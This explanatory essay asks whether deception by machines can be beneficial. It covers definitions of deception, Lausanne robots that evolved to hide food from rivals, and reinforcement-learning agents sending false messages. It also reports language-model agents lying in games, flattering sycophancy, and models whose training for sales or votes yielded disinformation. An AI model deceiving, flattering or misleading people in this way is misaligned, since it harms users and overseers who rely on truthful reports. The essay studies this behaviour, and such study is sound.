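# Can deception by AI be beneficial, and how should it be weighed against its risks?

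## What counts as deception by a machine, and who has a stake in it?

Artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and military researchers study deception by machines. A robot or computer program deceives when its behaviour leads a person, an animal or another machine into error because the error serves some end. Engineers build some systems to deceive, such as a robot that lays a false trail before it hides. Other systems learn to deceive during training, although nobody asked them to. AI safety researchers mostly treat deception as a defect to detect and remove. Armies and defenders of computer networks, however, deceive opponents on purpose, and a machine that does this well could help them.

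In 2020 Heather Roff, then an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, asked in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* whether deception that an AI system learns for itself might be a desirable trait. Her two main examples were AI agents defending a computer network, which may learn to send out misinformation, and swarms of battlefield robots, which could learn to escape an adversary's detection. She called for an analysis of "whether and to whom it is beneficial". She held that AI systems already deceive and would probably go on doing so, though she granted that such concerns might seem far off. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Deception*, described deception as a demonstrated risk in language models and AI agents.

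A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate mainly through local rules and signals, with no central controller directing each one. A drone in a swarm might keep a set distance from its neighbours, match their heading and pass on any warning it receives, and the group's movement results from many such exchanges. The swarm is adaptive if its behaviour changes through learning, through evolution (repeated selection of the rules that score best) or in response to an opponent. Monroe (2012) defines adaptation more strictly in *Deception*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, using a scale from Scott Gerwehr and Russell Glenn. A static deception, such as a camouflage uniform, stays the same whatever happens. A dynamic deception switches on under set conditions, as when a howitzer battery puts up nets each time it occupies a firing position. In an adaptive deception, the trigger or the ruse itself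 changes with experience. A swarm that scattered at every radar sweep would be dynamic on this scale. It would become adaptive if it tried new formations after losses and kept those that worked.

### The definitions

The answer to Roff's question depends partly on how deception is defined, and she starts from two definitions. Bond and Robinson (1988), who wrote on the evolution of deception, define it as false communication that benefits the communicator. Whaley (1982), a theorist of military deception, requires that someone provide information with the intent to manipulate another.

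In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin chose Bond and Robinson's definition for their work on deceptive robots because it covers unconscious and unintentional deception as well as deliberate deception. They break deception into five steps: the deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the target, or "mark", receives it, interprets it, and chooses an action influenced by it. Their example is a grasshopper coloured like rock and moss. The grasshopper doesn't need to think at any step: its body produces the colours, light carries them to a predator, and the predator sees only rock and moss and does not strike.

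According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is traditionally defined as to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers accept that a person can deceive by accident, but many reserve the word "mislead" for such cases. Thomas Carson proposed a weaker condition, under which the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he doesn't believe it is true. By this standard, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and persuades someone that it is, has deceived her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. This weaker condition suits machines, since a program may well produce a statement without holding any view of its truth.

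Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition, which Ward had developed with other co-authors, that keeps belief and intention but reads both from behaviour. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring one policy to another. If the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy were the outcome guaranteed, then it intended that outcome.

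Their example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and then attacks or holds back. S scores 2 if T holds back, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S therefore scores 2 by bluffing, but would score only 1 by retreating honestly, because T would attack.

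The weak S meets all three conditions. T falsely believes that S is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. S does not believe that it is strong, by the behavioural test, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. And if T were certain to hold back, a weak S would retreat and collect 3. Against the same T, bluffing raises S's average score from 2.8 under honest play to 2.9 and lowers T's from 1 to 0.9. T still has no better reply, because nine in ten of the defenders it meets are strong.

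### Three cases

Deception by a machine could include a robot in camouflage, a robot butler that answers "Very nice" when its owner asks how an unflattering coat looks, and a tax program that leaves income off a return. The last two examples are Roff's.

| Definition | Camouflaged robot | Butler | Tax program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Robinson | Deception | Not deception if only the owner gains | Deception if the taxpayer's gain counts as the program's |
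| Whaley | Deception by the people who painted it | Deception if the butler or its maker means to sway the owner | Not deception if the cause is an error |
| Formal definition | Deception if the robot chooses its concealment | Deception if the owner's decision is the reason for the answer | Deception if the tax office's decision is the reason for the omission |

The camouflaged robot clearly counts as deceptive under Bond and Robinson's definition, because its colours falsely indicate empty ground, the searcher walks past, and the robot survives. Wagner and Arkin add that success depends on the target, since colour does nothing against a searcher that relies on infrared. The case is harder under Whaley's definition, which requires intent, because paint has no intentions. One can answer that the army intended to deceive and the robot was its tool, an argument that Roff considers for AI deception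 generally. The formal definition gives a similar result for fixed paint, because it defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A robot that picks its hiding place according to how searchers behave would count as an agent.

Under Bond and Robinson's definition, the butler's answer is not deception if it spares the owner's feelings and gains the butler nothing, because the definition requires a benefit to the communicator. Roff remarks in a note that this excludes altruistic and paternalistic cases. The exclusion is awkward for an inquiry into who benefits from deception, since it rules out by definition the possibility that only the person deceived does. Monroe's definition, written for soldiers, requires injury to the target or advantage to the deceiver, so it also excludes white lies.

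The exclusion may be narrower in practice than it looks. If the butler's makers trained it on owners' ratings, flattery would raise its score, so the communicator would benefit after all. Chen and colleagues classify such sycophancy, in which a system puts the user's approval above accuracy, as a form of deception.

The butler may not intend its owner to believe anything false. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes a man, Paul, who sets out to make Mary like him and unintentionally gives her false beliefs in the process. Cohen calls this manipulation and argues that manipulation includes much of what people have traditionally called deception. A butler trained to keep its owner content could be in Paul's position, with the false belief about the coat as a by-product. The formal definition requires that S intentionally cause T's *decision* (to wear the coat, say, or to give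 a high rating) and that T have a false belief, but it does not require that S aim at the belief. It can therefore classify as deception what Cohen would count only as manipulation.

Roff describes the tax program as poorly specified or corrupted, and whether it deceives depends on which fault it has. A program that leaves out income because it misreads a form has made a mistake, but that description doesn't fit a program that has learned that leaving out income lowers the bill, even if the two returns look identical. The formal test is whether the program would be just as ready to file a full return if the tax office had to assess the lower sum anyway.

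Chen and colleagues suggest three signs of deception that an observer could check without inferring intent: the false signal becomes more likely as its value to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. A tax program that is merely faulty should omit deductions about as often as it omits income, so one that omits only income deserves suspicion.

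Their own definition has two drawbacks for Roff's purpose. It requires an actual or potential gain for the sender, which brings back the problem of the altruistic butler. It also compares the receiver's belief with the *sender's* belief, so it still relies on a mental state, which it was meant to avoid. *AI Deception* (2023), an earlier survey of the same name, does not require a gain. It defines a system's behavior as deceptive when the system systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth.

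For asking who benefits, deception is best defined roughly as behaviour that produces or sustains a false belief, or its functional equivalent in a machine, and that occurs because the error serves some end. That end may be the deceiver's, its owner's or even the deceived party's. "Functional equivalent" covers errors by systems that have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, such as image-recognition software that labels a plywood tank as a tank and directs fire at it. This definition requires more evidence, since an investigator must find out why a behaviour occurs as well as whom it misled. Borderline cases will remain. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) reports difficulty in naming any set of features common to all deceptions, and instead describes them as sharing a family resemblance.

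### Omission, design and theory of mind

Roff divides deceptive acts into commission, where an agent does something such as sending misinformation, and omission, where it withholds information or hides. Monroe reports a finer division by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan. In deception by commission, the deceiver helps to cause one of four results: the target acquires a false belief, keeps one, gives up a true one, or fails to acquire a true one. In deception by omission, the deceiver allows one of these results instead of helping to cause it.

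The line between omission and commission is not always clear for machines. Roff puts hiding under omission, but a robot that changes its colour to match a wall helps to cause the searcher's ignorance, which is commission on Chisholm and Feehan's scheme. A robot that stays silent while the searcher looks in the wrong place is a clearer case of omission. The tax return involves both, since leaving out a line is an omission but filing a false total is an act. The distinction matters to people who monitor a system because a false message leaves a record they can check, while a message that was never sent leaves none.

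Deception can also be designed or emergent. In designed deception, the builders specify the deceptive behavior. Wagner and Arkin, for example, gave their robot an algorithm that models the searcher, determines whether the situation warrants deception, and picks a false signal, such as tracks that lead away from the corridor where the robot hides. Emergent deception arises through learning or selection without anyone specifying it, as with robots that evolved false signals about food. Roff's swarms may fall between the two. Commanders who train a swarm to escape detection want to mislead the enemy, but the swarm develops the particular ruse during training, and perhaps no one has examined it beforehand.

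Emergent deception also explains how a machine can deceive without a theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Roff holds that intent requires this capacity. Anyone who considers intent essential to deception must therefore either deny that simpler machines deceive or attribute the intent to a human user. But she points out that agents can learn to hide resources or give false information without understanding what deception is. They can learn this through ordinary reinforcement. If an opponent tends to blunder after a certain signal, and the blunder brings reward, training makes the agent send that signal more often, and the agent need not represent the opponent's beliefs.

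Wagner and Arkin argue that a deceiver needs specific knowledge of its target, but that this knowledge need not be explicit. The grasshopper's colouring is suited to its predator's eyesight, even though the grasshopper knows nothing about eyes. A theory of mind is better understood as an aid to deception than as a requirement for it, and Roff expects systems that acquire one to deceive more often.

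### Four parties to one decoy

There are at least four parties to consider when asking whom deception benefits: the deceiver, its principal (the person or organisation the system acts for), the mark, and third parties (everyone else the deception affects).

Suppose that a swarm includes a cheap drone whose transmitter imitates the radar echo of a bomber. It is a decoy, an object or signal meant to pass for something more valuable or more dangerous. An air-defence crew fires at it. The drone, which is the deceiver, ends in pieces. The air force that launched it is the principal, and it has exchanged a cheap machine for an expensive missile and a safer passage for its real aircraft. The crew is the mark: it has spent the missile and shown the enemy where it is. Debris falls on a village whose inhabitants had no part in the contest. Other third parties may gain, for instance families living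 beside the missile battery, if the air force can now fly past and has no need to bomb it. (A decoy that posed as an ambulance would raise the further question of perfidy, the betrayal of an enemy's trust in a legal protection.)

This decoy does not fit Bond and Robinson's definition easily either, because the decoy, as the communicator, gains nothing from being destroyed. To make the definition fit, we have to count the swarm or the air force as the communicator, and that choice determines whose benefit matters.

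The same person can also be both principal and mark. The butler's owner is both, so deceiving people for their own good needs separate treatment. The taxpayer is the tax program's principal and at first profits at the expense of the tax office and, less directly, of other taxpayers. But if the program never disclosed the omission, the taxpayer was also a mark and may have to pay the penalty.

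## How does a robot swarm learn to deceive without being told to?

Researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, have bred robots that mislead one another without being programmed to. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) gave groups of small robots a lamp and a reason to compete for food, then let artificial evolution shape their behaviour, including how they used the lamp. Whether the robots came to guide or mislead one another depended on how the researchers formed each group and chose the parents of each new generation.

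### The arena, the network and the score

Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots. A colony foraged in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each source, which was grey for food and black for poison. Each robot had a light ring that could shine blue and a camera with a 360-degree view. Shining carried no direct penalty, but it could attract competitors. Only eight of the ten robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

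A small neural network controlled each robot. Two of its ten inputs registered food and poison. The other eight measured the red and the blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. Three outputs controlled the left track, the right track and the lamp. For each output, the network multiplied every input by a weight between −1 and 1, added up the results and mapped the sum to a value between −1 and 1. The lamp shone whenever its output was above zero.

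These thirty weights determined everything a robot did. Suppose the weights from red light to the lamp are positive and the weight from the food sensor to the lamp is strongly negative. The robot's lamp is then on as it drives around and turns off when it reaches food. The robot hides the food's location without representing anything about other robots, and changing one weight could make it signal that location instead.

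Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on the food disc and lost one if it was on the poison disc. Each colony went through ten one-minute trials. The score did not include lamp use. The first generation had random weights. After each generation, the researchers kept a fifth of the robots as parents, recombined some of their weights, made small random mutations and built the next thousand robots. They repeated this for 500 generations in a physics simulator. Real robots loaded with the evolved weights behaved the same way.

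### Four ways of choosing parents

The researchers varied how closely related the robots in a colony were and whether parents were selected individually or by colony. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents were either the 200 best individuals in the population or all the members of the 20 best colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times from new random weights, and also evolved control colonies with their lamps disabled.

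| Colony members | Parents | Where the robots tended to shine | Colony score against no lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food (12 runs) or near poison (8 runs) | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Lower |

In her doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) puts the three gains at 7 to 17 per cent and the loss at 4.7 per cent.

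In the treatments that gained, a robot benefited from guiding another to food. If a clone loses its place at the food to another clone, its weights can still be passed on because the winner carries the same ones and may become a parent. An unrelated robot in a population selected by colony passes on its weights only if its whole colony does well. But an unrelated robot selected on its own score doesn't benefit from guiding a neighbour, which takes up one of the eight places and competes with it to become a parent.

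Honest signalling also varied in reliability. In the runs that settled on warning about poison, clones selected by colony lit up 82 per cent of the time when they detected it, compared with 18 per cent for clones selected individually and 24 per cent for unrelated robots selected by colony. Some honest codes also worked better than others. Among clones selected by colony, those that marked food scored higher than those that marked poison, but no run switched codes in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal while the others kept their old response would have sent them the wrong way.

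In all 20 runs of the fourth treatment, robots tended to shine when they were far from the food. In 17 of those runs, the others still tended to approach the light, though one would expect them to learn to avoid it.

### Why robots kept following the light

Floreano and colleagues suspected that the attraction had evolved earlier, when the light was useful. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this with unrelated robots selected individually. In one experiment the lamps flashed at random, and the robots could not evolve to control them. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, and their light showed where it was. After nine generations the robots were consistently drawn to blue light.

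In a second experiment, evolution could also change the use of the lamp. The team measured how much the light revealed by ranking the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue and recording how often the food lay in each. If *p* is the share of time for each rank, the information in the light is

*I* = (log 4 − *H*) / log 4, where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

*I* is 0 if the food is equally likely to lie in any quarter, and 1 if it always lies in the quarter of the same rank. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, roughly the value it would have if the food lay in the bluest quarter 50% of the time, rather than the 25% expected by chance.

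By then the light was attracting other robots, so those that stayed dark while feeding kept more of the food. The information conveyed by the light fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, the robots lit up much less near food than near poison.

However, the robots never entirely stopped shining near food. As light became a less reliable sign of food, robots responded to it less, so a robot that shone near food attracted fewer competitors and lost less. Selection against shining therefore weakened, while mutation kept producing robots that shone. Selection and mutation balanced after about 50 to 100 generations, leaving a very mixed population. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never shone near food, but 11.2 per cent shone there more than half the time.

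The robots kept following the light because it remained a weak hint of where the food was. So many robots gathered there that even a few lit lamps helped others find it. Mitri and colleagues checked this by cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. The robots then lit their lamps near food a third less often, but more of them were there, so the light indicated the food's location about as well as before.

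### Hiding or lying?

The 2007 paper called the strategy deceptive, and Discover later ran the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Mitri concluded in her thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information.

Two findings support her. The robots shone their lights less often than at the start, and the drop was largest near the food, which looks more like hiding than misleading others. Also, robots that were slightly attracted to blue light (0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1) had the highest average score, so for most robots the light was an unreliable guide but not a misleading one.

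However, the thesis itself describes deceptive signals as ones that leave receivers worse off than if they had not perceived them, and colonies in the fourth treatment did 4.7 per cent worse than colonies without lamps. Mitri attributes this loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots that reacted very strongly to the light, in either direction, and scored close to zero. But so few robots would lower the average by only about 2 per cent, so they probably explain only part of the loss.

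If deception includes keeping others in error because their error serves some end, the robots that went dark deceived by omission. Going dark spread because itjkept rivals searching elsewhere. A robot that lit up in the wrong place and drew rivals away would be deceiving by commission, but it is unclear from the experiments how often that happened.

### Relatedness and reliable signals

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) compared five degrees of relatedness, always selecting the best individuals. Each group had eight robots, with room for six at the food. They defined relatedness as the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group of six clones and two outsiders, for example, relatedness is (6 × 5) / (8 × 7), or 0.54.

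Across 30 populations at each level of relatedness, signals became more reliable as relatedness rose (a correlation of 0.58), and groups with more reliable signals foraged better (0.84). The team also evolved robots that could not see blue light, and these did better than unrelated robots that could.

Biologists explain such results with Hamilton's rule, which Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested on foraging robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. A behaviour that helps others spreads when *rb* − *c* > 0, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper. For a robot that shines at the food, *c* is lost feeding time. If *r* is zero, no benefit to others can make up for that loss. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the 2011 test, in which robots could push small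 tokens alone or large ones together. Unrelated robots pushed the small tokens, which brought them more individually, while related robots worked together on the large ones even though each gained less by doing so.

The pattern also holds in bacteria. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports that chemical signalling between cells partly broke down when researchers lowered relatedness within evolving populations.

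The amount of signalling in a swarm was a poor guide to its honesty. When emitting light carried no penalty, related and unrelated robots did so about equally often, but more light went with better foraging among clones and worse foraging among unrelated robots. To judge a swarm's honesty, an observer would have to compare its signals with the facts.

### One selfish agent in an honest team

Like evolution, reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, can produce misleading messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) showed this in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated agents that moved on a grid and sent numerical messages to their neighbours. The researchers first trained a team to maximise its total reward. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward, and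 kept the other agents' behaviour fixed.

The selfish agent learned by following the gradient

*g* = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(*a*ⱼ | *z*) · *A* ].

Here πⱼ(*a*ⱼ | *z*) is the probability that agent *j* takes action *a*ⱼ given what the agents observe. *A* measures how much better than expected the selfish agent did, and the gradient ∇ is taken only with respect to the selfish agent's parameters. The sum covers all agents because the selfish agent's messages affect what its teammates do. If a teammate's move turned out well for the selfish agent, training changed the messages to make that move more likely, regardless of whether the messages were true.

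The table gives average scores per agent. "Mute" means that the selfish agent could not send messages.

| Task | Selfish agent: mute, then sending | Each teammate: mute, then sending | After the team retrained: selfish agent, each teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a grid (6 agents) | 45.5, 103.7 | 58.6, 45.6 | 32.9, 60.8 |
| Covering one side of a divided grid (6 agents) | 27.6, 90.9 | 47.5, 34.8 | 10.4, 50.8 |
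| Reaching assigned goals (16 agents) | 17.8, 37.7 | 28.0, 8.9 | 5.6, 27.1 |

In the two coverage tasks, an agent earned reward for each cell it was the first to visit. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct what an agent had seen from the messages it sent. The cooperative agents' messages were truthful, while the selfish agent sent false reports of which cells it had covered. The false reports misled its teammates about the grid and presumably left more unvisited cells for it to claim.

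The group's loss depended on the task. On the full grid, the selfish agent gained about 58 points by sending messages, and its five teammates together lost about 65. On the divided grid, the gain and the loss were almost equal, so lying mainly moved reward from the team to the liar and hardly changed total coverage. In the third task, the liar gained about 20 points and its fifteen teammates together lost about 287. These sums are rough because scores varied widely between episodes, but the difference between the tasks is large.

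Misleading messages helped the selfish agent only when the agents competed for the same cells and its teammates could not adapt. In an environment without that competition, being able to send them made no difference. Once the team resumed training, it recovered almost all of its losses, and the selfish agent ended up earning less than it had when it could not send messages. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence for agents already in use, in which they check on their neighbours using a model built from the neighbours' past actions.

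### Groups of language-model agents

Recent experiments have looked for deception among agents built on large language models. The Lausanne robots began with random weights, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing, including accounts of lies and bluffs. If these agents deceive one another in a game, the tendency may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from anything they learned in the game.

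*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game announced they would do next with what they then did. When the agents had no permission to lie, 44 per cent of their announcements were false, compared with 65 per cent when they had permission. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. The measure may overstate lying, since it also counts agents that changed their minds between turns.

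In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other also deceived by default, at rates above 84 per cent in single-round bidding. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive but did not help them win. Deception increased as the agents revised their strategies over repeated rounds, which is closer to what happened in Lausanne.

Models differ greatly in how often they lie without being told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents that only stood to gain from lying with agents instructed to lie. When trust was low, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9 per cent of the time under incentive alone and 88 per cent under instruction, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied 53 and 86 per cent of the time. The instructed agents also received a deceptive role and worked examples, so the gap does not measure the effect of the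 instruction alone. Still, a model that lies often when instructed may rarely lie when it only has an incentive.

Some experiments use rules that give agents a motive to deceive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had agents play Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out. Because the impostor's role calls for lying, the game is better evidence of how agents deceive than of whether they would start deceiving on their own.

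In the nearest parallel to the Lausanne selection, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The targets were customers and voters rather than fellow agents, but the cause looks similar, since training rewarded success with the audience and deception helped to achieve it.

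### From foraging robots to military swarms

The Lausanne experiments partly answer Roff's question about whom deception benefits by showing that who can gain depends on the reward rule. When a robot's success depended on the colony or benefited its clones, the robots' signals helped the whole colony. When each unrelated robot competed for itself, hiding food gave a robot an edge over its neighbours. But once hiding was common, the average robot did worse than if none of them had had a lamp. Hiding persisted because the researchers chose parents by rank, so a robot only had to beat the others. An owner who wanted the colony to collect food would also have lost out. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent kept its gain only as long as its teammates could not adapt.

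These results concern deception within a group. Deceiving an enemy, as Roff's battlefield swarm would, is a separate problem with its own conditions for success. The experiments are fairly reassuring about the swarm's internal messages. Drones that run identical software and train on a single mission score resemble the clones selected by colony, which developed useful signals in all 20 runs. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* makes the general point that a swarm serves its user's objective better the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's.

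Engineers could still reintroduce the conflict by accident. They might score drones individually because this makes it easier to see which behaviour worked, and because it can improve performance. In the Lausanne colonies without lamps, unrelated robots foraged better when the researchers selected individuals rather than colonies. Drones from different suppliers or allied forces might also pursue separate objectives while competing for targets, bandwidth or charging points.

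These robots differ from military systems in other ways too. They had one food source, could signal without penalty, and could not recognise one another or remember who had misled them. Drones can authenticate messages and keep logs, which should make deception easier to detect. Mitri notes that she did not model any particular natural communication system, that several food sources might change the dynamics, and that surprising results can be artefacts of the robots.

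Each run of evolution also involved half a million one-minute trials, which would take almost a year in real time. A military swarm could not get that much experience against a real enemy, so it would have to learn mostly in simulation. The Lausanne behaviour carried over from simulator to hardware, but the arena was bare and the opponents were other robots of the same make. An enemy's sensors and tactics are much harder to simulate, and a ruse that works in training may depend on a mistake in the simulation.

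## When does deceiving an opponent help a group of robots?

Deceiving an opponent helps a robot only if the robot benefits from the opponent's mistake. Wagner and Arkin turned this idea into two conditions that a robot can check before it deceives another agent (the mark). First, the robot and the mark must be in conflict, so that outcomes good for one tend to be bad for the other. Without conflict, a true message would serve the robot just as well. Second, the robot's outcome must depend on the mark's choice, or the robot would gain nothing from the mark's error.

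### Checking the conditions and choosing a signal

The robot works from an outcome matrix, a table of what each side gains or loses under every pair of actions. From this it calculates one score for dependence and another for how far the two sides' interests agree, where 1 is full agreement and −1 is full conflict. In Wagner and Arkin's examples, the robot considers deception when dependence is above 0.66 and agreement is below −0.33. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, met both conditions with scores of 0.8 and −0.8. A game in which both players do best by cooperating did not. Wagner and Arkin also list a purely competitive game as meeting both conditions, although its dependence score of 0.5 is below their cut-off, so the cut-offs are best treated as approximate.

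They then filled 1,000 matrices with random values, and 191 of them met both conditions. A simulated robot that deceived in those 191 cases earned significantly more overall than one that never deceived, even when a fifth of its deceptions failed. But the simulation didn't test the robot's ability to deceive, because the mark automatically acted on a false matrix whenever a deception counted as successful. The results therefore show how often a robot could gain from deception, but not how hard it would be to deceive successfully.

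To choose a signal, the robot first finds which of the mark's possible actions would hurt the robot most. It then draws up the matrix it wants the mark to believe, in which that action looks worse than it is and the alternatives look better. Finally, it predicts how each signal it can produce would change the mark's expectations, and sends the one that would bring them closest to that matrix.

Suppose the robot hides in the left of three corridors. If it could place heat, sound and tracks in the right corridor, Wagner and Arkin's model predicts that a seeker able to sense all three would go right, because it would be 93 per cent sure the robot was there and give each of the other corridors about a 3 per cent chance.

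The robot's prediction is only as good as its knowledge of the seeker, and a simulated game of hide-and-seek tested how much that knowledge matters. Each seeker had some combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors at all. The hider could ask the seeker up to three questions about its sensors, which the seeker answered truthfully, and then lay a false trail of heat, sound or tracks. The hider escaped 78 per cent of the time when it asked nothing and 95 per cent when it asked all three questions, which is about as well as it could do. If all eight combinations of sensors were equally common, a perfect deceiver would escape about 96 per cent of the time, because the one seeker in eight with no sensors would have to guess and would find the hider one time in three.

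An experiment with real robots went less smoothly. The hider drove towards one hiding place, knocked over coloured markers on the way, and then turned off to another. It escaped in 15 of 20 trials, barely more than the 13 or so expected if the seeker had simply guessed. The problem was mostly the driving, because in seven trials the hider knocked over the wrong markers or none. In the other 13, the hider carried out the deception as planned and the seeker went to the wrong place every time, which would happen by luck only about once in 200 attempts.

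These were all single encounters, in which the seeker had no chance to learn that trails could be false. Shim and Arkin, in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, simulated a longer contest based on tree squirrels, which visit empty caches when a rival is near. A robot stored items in three places and patrolled them, staying longer where it had stored more. A rival watched for long stops and raided those places. If the robot switched to patrolling three empty places whenever it detected the rival, the rival took an average of 10.4 minutes to find a real cache and begin raiding it, instead of 7.7. Deception made this take about a third longer, which is useful if help is on its way or the stores will soon be moved.

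### Bluffing in a mob

Some deceptions need a group. Arabian babblers, small birds of the Israeli desert, gather to harass a predator until it gives up, which is called mobbing. A weak bird that joins the mob is bluffing, because it makes the mob look more dangerous but is easy to catch if the predator attacks. Davis (2012), in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, used mobbing as a model for robots that pretend to be strong.

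Biologists have long asked why such signals carry any information. The handicap principle holds that a signal stays reliable if it is too demanding for weak individuals to send. Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen argued in 1993 that some bluffing can persist without destroying the signaling system, and Davis built his simulation on their model.

Arkin's *Robots that Need to Mislead* reports that in simulated mobs of birds, bluffing was the best strategy when bluffers brought the mob up to the minimum size needed to make the predator flee, because no bird was then attacked. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest mortality because the penalty for bluffing was high. When Davis and Arkin lowered that penalty, some bluffing could reduce deaths even if the predator attacked, perhaps because a larger mob spread the risk over more birds.

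An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the mob matters so much. Suppose a predator gives up when it faces eight birds. If six strong birds are mobbing it, two weak ones can bring the number to eight, and all of them are safe. If only four strong birds are mobbing it, the two weak ones bring the number to six. The predator then attacks and can easily catch the weak birds, which could have stayed under cover.

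When a group of robots makes a show of force, a robot with a flat battery or a broken weapon must choose whether to join. It should join only if it will complete the required number, but with only local information it may not know whether it will. Babblers have a similar problem when a raptor approaches, according to Heifetz, Heller and Ostreiher's *Do Arabian babblers play mixed strategies in a “volunteer's dilemma”?*. Each bird must decide at once whether to flee or to expose itself and call at the raptor, which is likely to be put off if enough birds call. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each bird calls with some probability, independently of the others.

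When weak birds decide independently whether to join the mob, too few may join. If the mob needs two of four weak birds and each joins with probability one half, this happens 31 per cent of the time, and in most of those cases a single bird exposes itself for nothing. Robots that can communicate could do better by agreeing that exactly two will join, provided that the opponent can't listen in and that the robots are right about the predator's limit. In a press release about the simulation, Georgia Tech concluded that the reward for deceit by a few agents sometimes outweighs the risk of being caught.

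### Why bluffing has to stay rare

The mobbing model assumes that the group size needed to frighten the predator is fixed. But an opponent that meets many bluffers should become harder to frighten, and a short calculation shows when this happens.

Suppose half of all the robots an opponent meets are strong. Every strong robot signals strength, and so does a share *b* of the weak ones. Among 100 robots, 50 send the signal truthfully and 50*b* send it falsely. The chance that a signal is true is therefore

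50 / (50 + 50*b*) = 1 / (1 + *b*).

If one in ten weak robots bluffs, a signal is true with probability 0.91, and the opponent has good reason to believe it. If all weak robots bluff, the probability is 0.5, the same as before any signal, so the signal carries no information.

How much doubt the opponent will tolerate depends on what it could gain or lose by attacking. If it gains 3 by attacking a weak robot and loses 2 by attacking a strong one, attacking gives it a net gain on average when the chance that the robot is strong is below 0.6. That chance, 1/(1 + *b*), falls below 0.6 once *b* exceeds two thirds.

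The change at that point is abrupt. With 33 bluffers among the 50 weak robots, the opponent attacks only the 17 that admit to being weak and leaves the other 83 alone. With 35 bluffers, it attacks all 100, so two extra bluffs remove the protection those 83 had, including the 50 strong robots that were telling the truth.

But each weak robot does better by bluffing as long as the signal still works. Robots trained on individual scores would therefore tend to push *b* past the limit. The Lausanne robots similarly ended up worse off when each competed for itself. A commander who trains the whole group on one score could keep *b* below the limit.

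More generally, if a share *s* of the robots is strong and the opponent attacks below a probability θ, bluffing works up to

*b* = *s*(1 − θ) / [(1 − *s*)θ].

Bluffs have to be rare compared with true signals, but when enough robots are strong, this can hold even if nearly every weak robot bluffs. With θ at 0.6 and only a fifth of the robots strong, at most one weak robot in six can bluff safely. With nine tenths strong, the formula gives a number above 1, so every weak robot can bluff safely. Likewise, the weak defenders in the war game described earlier always bluffed and were always believed.

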